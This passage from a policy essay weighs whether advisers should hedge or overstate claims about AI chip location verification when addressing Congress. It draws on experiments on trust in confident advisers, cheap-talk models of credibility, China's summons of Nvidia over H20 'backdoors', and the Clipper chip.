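| Vivalt and Coville | Policymakers, practitioners and researchers | Beliefs about a programme's effect | No |
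| Sasaki and colleagues | Local officials and private-sector employees | Predictions and hypothetical choices | No |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | Beliefs, and whether the municipality adopted a policy | Yes |

Only Hjort and colleagues recorded a real decision by officials, and they did not vary the hedging. None of these studies included an opponent who quoted the caveats to the audience, although that risk is central to the case for leaving caveats out.

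### The AI Action Plan and "explore"

Location verification for advanced chips is a prominent example of a hedged idea that became US government policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department and two White House offices to "explore", with industry, using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan set no deadline and did not claim that the technology was secure. The following month, a senior official spoke of "discussion about potentially the types of software or physical changes you could make", as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

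Several firmer proposals did worse. Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill for fiscal 2026 and did not enact the model bill that Green-Lowe's organisation wrote. The Action Plan said to "require" federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen for dangerous orders. A year later, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* complained that screening was still not mandatory. Meanwhile, by December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill.

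These cases cannot show that hedging works better than firmness. The Action Plan's wording doesn't reveal what the White House had heard before writing it. By then, members of Congress had introduced a bill that said "shall" and told reporters that the technology existed. White House staff may have listened to those firm claims and softened them, in which case confidence got the idea noticed and the hedge came later. "Explore" is also a smaller request than "shall". An official who would refuse to impose a mandate can easily agree to explore one, so comparing how the two proposals fared is not a fair test of hedging.

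Looking only at successful proposals is also misleading. Suppose advocates send Congress 100 firm proposals and 20 hedged ones, and Congress adopts 5% of each, which is five firm proposals and one hedged one. Someone who studied only those six would think firmness helped, although it made no difference. The failures are hard to count because a hedged memo that nobody answered usually leaves no public record.

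A mechanism's weakness can also cause both the hedging and the proposal's failure. A careful adviser hedges more about proof of training than about location verification, because proof of training needs more research. If Congress then ignores proof of training, the reason may be the technology rather than the adviser's wording.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write two accurate briefing notes on the same mechanism, one with a vague warning and one with a firm request and stated conditions. They could send each note to a random half of the 535 congressional offices and count how many asked for a meeting. If 20% asked for one after the firm note and 10% after the vague one, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the figures were 20% and 15%, the experiment could easily miss a real effect,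 because Congress has too few offices for a precise answer. Researchers also couldn't honestly send an overstated note, so the experiment would not test the comparison that matters most to the defence of overstatement.

### One request in three versions

Suppose an adviser in the summer of 2025 wanted Congress to require location checks, when the best evidence was the demonstration on an H100 chip. The adviser could have asked in any of these ways.

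| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Overstated | Location verification is proven and secure. Congress should require it on every exported AI chip within 180 days, which will end smuggling to China. |
| Vaguely hedged | Location verification may help to reduce chip smuggling, although there is some uncertainty about how well it would work. Congress could consider it, and it warrants further research. |
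| Firm, with stated conditions | Congress should order the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips within a year. Engineers have made the check work on an Nvidia chip, usually to within about 100 km on good networks (range 10 to 1,000 km). Nobody has yet seriously tried to cheat it. Commerce should pay a skilled team to try within six months, and use inspections instead if the team can do it for less than a chip is worth. |

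Price and Stone's results suggest that many listeners would think whoever wrote the overstated version knew the most. Gaertig and Simmons found that advisers benefited from a confident manner but not from false certainty, so the writer might have done just as well by confidently giving a range. The overstated version also promises more than anyone could check in 2025, so an opponent could challenge it simply by asking who tested the security.

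The vaguely hedged version would probably do worst. It is close to the verbal warning that reduced trust in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, and its author sounds like the adviser who was "not sure". It also gives Commerce nothing to do. Yet organisations sometimes choose vagueness because they think it will make officials listen. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission that about ten civil society groups made to an international consultation. It named no specific AI risk, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own. Nobody has reported which submission had more effect.

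The firm version with conditions gives its main number with a range, and adding a range had little effect on trust in the BBC experiment. An official can also learn from it what to do and what result should change the plan. However, its most important hedge, that nobody has seriously tried to cheat the system, concerns the quality of the evidence rather than the margin of error around a number. Van der Bles and colleagues left this kind of uncertainty to future research. This version is also nearly three times as long as the overstated one, which would count against it in a short meeting.

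The earlier model of legislative windows gives a rough estimate of how much this might matter. In that model, an unconditional mandate was worth 4 once enacted, a mandate that depended on a reliable test was worth 6, and the overstated request had a 50% chance of passing. Suppose that hedges reduce legislators' support as much as they reduced the public's trust in a number, and that support follows a bell curve. A loss of 0.15 standard deviations would lower the chance of passing from 50% to 44%, and a loss of 0.55 would lower it to 29%.

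Overstated: 0.50 × 4 = 2.0

Vaguely hedged: 0.29 × 4 ≈ 1.2

Firm, with stated conditions: 0.44 × 6 ≈ 2.6

The conditional request has a higher expected value than the overstated version because it would lead to a better law, which makes up for its lower chance of passing. This holds as long as its hedges lower readers' trust by less than about 0.43 standard deviations. If the sentence about cheating damaged trust as much as a vague warning does, the conditional request would be worth only about 1.7, less than the overstated version. The calculation can only show which missing fact matters most, because readers' trust in an unemployment figure is a poor substitute for votes in Congress.

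It is therefore unproven that hedging causes a large loss. The best evidence suggests that giving numerical ranges causes only a small one, at least among the public. There is no measurement of the effect of openly admitting that nobody has tested a security feature, but the recollections Manski collected are a reason to take the worry seriously.

Opponents would quote such an admission, but they would have objected without it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates untested no matter how confidently advocates described the technology. An adviser who raises the problem first can also propose a response, such as paying people to try to cheat the system, whereas an opponent who raises it will propose only delay.

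The premise that overstating is the only remedy is the weakest of the three. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues for early action while acknowledging critical uncertainties about the future of AI, so urging action doesn't require claiming certainty. Kalil, the former White House official, wanted both a definite action and the evidence for it. An adviser can also firmly recommend what Congress should do while specifying what nobody knows yet.

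Advisers sometimes have room for only one line, as in a heading, a press quotation or a passing remark, but they can still choose one that is true. In 2025 they could have said, "It works on an Nvidia chip. Pay someone to try to break it, then require it."

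## What a false claim of readiness costs

An adviser who calls an untested mechanism secure may win a legislator's vote. If the claim proves false, the adviser may lose credibility with that legislator and influence over later votes. The size of the loss depends on whether the two will deal with each other again and whether the legislator ever learns that the claim was false.

### A single conversation

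Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a case in which a better-informed sender messages a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender wants something slightly different. They showed that the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that more information gets through when the two want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof but confirmed that equilibria with this kind of partial reporting exist.

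Suppose a mechanism's true readiness is a number between 0 and 1, and the legislator considers every value equally likely. The legislator wants a law whose strength matches the readiness, while the adviser wants one that is 0.1 stronger. If the legislator believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. If the legislator expected this and subtracted 0.1, the adviser would add more, so the legislator could not keep believing any exact figure.

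The adviser can still choose between two rough messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The legislator responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true readiness is 0.2, the adviser would like a law of 0.3. The low message produces a law that is 0.15 too weak for the adviser, and the high one a law that is 0.35 too strong, so it pays to be honest. At a readiness of exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4 and the two messages are equally bad:

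0.4 − 0.15 = 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25

With half the bias, the adviser could use three messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no message would be informative, and the legislator would act on the average, 0.5.

The legislator in this example is not fooled on average, but makes worse laws because the advice lacks detail. The adviser loses too, since the average squared gap between the law and what the adviser wanted rises from 0.01 when the legislator can trust exact figures to about 0.041 when they can't. An adviser would therefore gain from being trusted, even by a legislator who knew about the bias.

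Legislators know roughly what a chipmakers' association wants, so they can discount what it tells them. But they will also discount the industry's accurate warnings, such as Nvidia's point that smugglers might spoof a location check. A think tank's bias is harder to see, so its record of accuracy matters more.

### Building trust and spending it

A legislator who deals with the same adviser repeatedly can learn from the adviser's record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. But in some situations, they can benefit if they "cash in" on that reputation by using the trust to get a false claim accepted.

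Suppose a congressional office thinks an adviser is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of claims proving true, or careless, with 50%. After three true claims, the office should put the chance that the adviser is careful at 85%. One false claim then reduces it to 54%, close to the initial 50%. The adviser is most tempted to use the office's trust to pass off a false claim of readiness when the current decision matters more to them than all the later ones, as it might when Congress is about to attach their main proposal to a must-pass bill.

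Some people give up a short-term gain to protect their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment on joint ventures in which the leader had private information about the returns, and investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. Leaders sometimes did not recommend an investment that might have been profitable for them, so that followers would believe them at other times.

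Caring about one's reputation doesn't always lead to honesty, however. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that experts who want to seem well informed typically don't want to report exactly what they have observed. Imagine that everyone thinks there is a 90% chance that a chip's key is safe, and an engineer runs a test that is right 70% of the time. The test suggests that the key is not safe. The chance that it is safe nevertheless remains:

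(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

An engineer who only wants to be proved right will say the key is safe, and Congress will never hear about the worrying test. If the engineer had started out 50% confident that the key was safe, the same result would have lowered that confidence to 30%, and the engineer would have reported the problem.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found this pattern in the laboratory, where people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. Many also told the truth when it was not in their interest. The people judging them overreacted to whether a report proved accurate, so an adviser who makes one honest mistake may lose more trust than the mistake deserves.

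### The credibility cost in the waiting model

The earlier model of legislative windows left out the credibility cost, which we can call *R*. The adviser pays it if the firm claim gets the mechanism enacted, which has a 50% chance, and the mechanism then fails, which has a 40% chance:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Firm claim: 2.0 − 0.2*R*

Hedged claim: 0.8

The firm claim is worth more only while *R* is below 6, which is a high threshold, since the failed law itself does harm worth only 5. But if there is a 50% chance of another window, waiting for a test is worth 1.5, and the firm claim is worth more than that only while *R* is below 2.5.

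To see how large 6 is, suppose that a public mistake halves the chance that each later proposal passes. A hedged proposal worth 0.8 would then lose 0.4, so the loss would reach 6 only if the adviser had 15 such proposals still to make. Few advisers will make 15 major proposals to the same offices. Self-interest may therefore not be enough to prevent a false claim, particularly if legislators are unlikely to notice the failure. If they notice one failure in four, the threshold rises from 6 to 24.

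The model also assumes that an adviser who hedged loses nothing when the mechanism fails, because they had warned that it might. But legislators may forget the warning and blame both advisers equally. In that case, the hedged claim is worth 0.8 − 0.08*R*, and the firm claim is worth more until *R* reaches 10, when neither is worth making. An adviser who hedges therefore has reason to keep a written record of the warning.

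### Who pays

The group that makes a false claim may escape many of the consequences. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the Chip Security Act and closed the same year, so a congressional office disappointed by the law could no longer hold the endorsement against the organisation. Its former staff might still suffer, but only if people connected them with it.

Other researchers can't escape as easily, because a busy legislator may remember only that "the AI safety people" were wrong. Suppose that a failure costs the group responsible 2, and costs each of ten other groups 1. The responsible group counts only its own loss, and sees a firm claim worth:

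2.0 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6

This is twice the value of the hedged claim. But the total loss is 12, and counting all of it gives:

2.0 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.4

The field as a whole would have been better off if the group had said nothing. These figures are invented, but the group will underestimate the harm its claim does whenever other groups share the blame. The other groups have a reason to correct the claim before Congress acts on it, but each may prefer to leave an awkward public disagreement to someone else.

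### When nobody learns the outcome

Sah and colleagues tested how much a confident adviser loses by being wrong. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs. They then saw an adviser's estimate, could revise their own, and learned the true weight. The researchers invented the advisers, making the confident ones 95% sure on average and the cautious ones 30%. Each adviser was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five.

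Participants rated confident advisers as slightly more credible than others when the advisers were right (4.00 against 3.67 on average), but less credible when they were wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Participants also moved their own estimates less towards the advice of advisers who had been wrong, but the advisers' confidence had no significant effect on how far they moved.

The second study, with 377 people, varied what participants could find out. When they never learned whether the adviser was right, those with a confident adviser moved 93% of the way towards the advice and those with a cautious adviser moved 60%, regardless of the adviser's accuracy. When participants could pay to check the adviser's accuracy, 53% of those with a cautious adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and made people less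 likely to discover that it was wrong.

Guessing weights is a low-stakes task, and congressional staff can ask rival experts, but a legislator may still be more like the participants who never learned the answer than those who learned it within seconds. If a smuggler copied a chip's key to another device, the records would look the same as if location verification were working. Officials would discover the failure only if an inspector visited, an informant talked or the chip turned up somewhere else. An adviser therefore risks less by falsely claiming that location verification resists cheating than by falsely claiming that it can run on an Nvidia chip, which anyone with the chip could disprove.

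### How China's regulator used American claims

Foreign regulators hear claims of readiness too, not just legislators. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export restrictions. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip in China.

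Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". In the version in PC Gamer's *Nvidia claims H20 chips do not have backdoors*, the capabilities "are ready". The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a translation in which the chips already "have location tracking". The difference matters because a technology can be mature without being built into the H20.

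Fudzilla's *Beijing gives Nvidia a kicking over H20 chip* (2025) pointed out that the regulator named no experts and published no proof. The regulator did mention that American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) linked this to Bill Foster's proposal and the White House's AI Action Plan.

Ten days later, Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), a state media article, named two sources. It reported that Foster had confidently called the technology mature, and it cited the Center for a New American Security's on-chip governance report for the claim that leading companies' chips already had many of the necessary functions. The regulator may have relied on the same two sources, but an article published after the summons can't prove that it did.

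The regulator may have drawn on Foster, but its statement went further than his. He had told Reuters that tracking was readily available, but that stopping unlicensed chips from starting up would be more complex. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) quotes another statement from that May, in which he said only that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. The word "mature" overstated the readiness of both tracking and remote shutdown, especially shutdown. Location verification was a laboratory prototype in July 2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still thought that remote off-switches needed research and development.

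It is uncertain how much the American claims influenced the regulator. China's Ministry of State Security had already warned about backdoors in foreign chips on 21 July, and officials who wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips had a reason to cast doubt on the H20. Even so, Geopolitechs considered the American plans for location verification the key reason for the summons. A more careful description might not have prevented the summons, since a suspicious government could object to tracking that was only feasible.

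The immediate harm fell on Nvidia, which had just ordered 300,000 H20s worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times. The summons was not a penalty, but it could have led to a formal security review like the one the American memory maker Micron failed in 2023, after which some Chinese companies had to stop using its products. American advocates who opposed selling the H20 to China might have welcomed this. Suspicion among buyers in friendly countries would hurt them more, because location verification needs chip owners to cooperate. The model's *R* leaves out such harms, which can arise before Congress has passed anything.

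### The Clipper chip

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and compared the idea to the Clipper chip. The US government announced Clipper in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen in when the law allowed. Each chip sent a block of data with the call that contained the call's key in a form investigators could unlock with a second key. Two government agencies each held half of that second key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the block passed a check.

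In 1994, while the government was still promoting the chip, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. He showed that the check was only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values, so a user's computer could try random blocks until one passed. The government would then be unable to unlock the user's encrypted call.

Blaze's attack defeated the one feature that the government wanted and the user might not, though it did not help anyone eavesdrop. A smuggler would try to do the same to location verification. The case shows that one outside researcher with the hardware can find a flaw that the chip's sponsors missed, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test a mechanism before Congress requires it.

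The comparison with AI chips fails in several other ways. Clipper let the government read private conversations, while a timed ping shows roughly where a chip is. Clipper's users could choose other encryption products, but companies that want the most advanced AI chips have few alternatives. Blaze's attack needed only computing time, whereas a smuggler would have to extract a key from a chip or rent a fast private line to fake its location. If location verification failed, the Commerce Department could replace it with inspections, as drafts of the Chip Security Act allowed.

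We also can't use Clipper to measure how much harm a false claim of security does, because privacy campaigners and technology companies had opposed the scheme before Blaze published, and it might have failed without him. But its bad reputation has lasted for decades. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". People who had nothing to do with Clipper now have to explain why their proposals are different.

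### What understatement costs

Calling a workable mechanism impossible also does harm. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was impossible to find AI chips after they were sold, according to Asia Times. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, told the same outlet that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale". That December, Nvidia presented a tool that could report which country a chip was in.

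Smuggling continued in the meantime. In August 2025 American authorities announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of smuggling GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars, as 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. If smugglers kept taking 140,000 chips a year to China, the CAIS Action Fund's figure for 2024, and location verification would have deterred 30% of this, one year of delay let through:

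0.3 × 140,000 = 42,000 chips, worth $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion

Nobody has measured the 30%. But even if the checks had deterred only 1%, those chips would have been worth $50 million to $70 million, compared with at most $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. This comparison leaves out what exporters would spend on compliance. It also leaves out the harm an American official would see in China having the chips, which could far exceed their price.

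A cautious researcher can do similar damage without any commercial motive. In the waiting model, a law is worth enacting if the mechanism has more than a one in three chance of working. Suppose that a researcher believes the chance is 60% but says 30%, for fear of looking foolish later. The law, which is worth 4 on the researcher's real estimate, now appears to be worth:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5

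If a legislator believed the researcher, they would reject the mechanism. Probably nobody would ever blame the researcher, because nobody could show that a ping would have stopped a particular chip from being smuggled.

Companies also seem to face few consequences for understating what they can do, especially when they never put their private view in writing, as Foster said of Nvidia. If a congressional committee had asked Nvidia to state its technical position in a signed and dated letter, the committee could have compared that letter with the tool Nvidia presented in December 2025.
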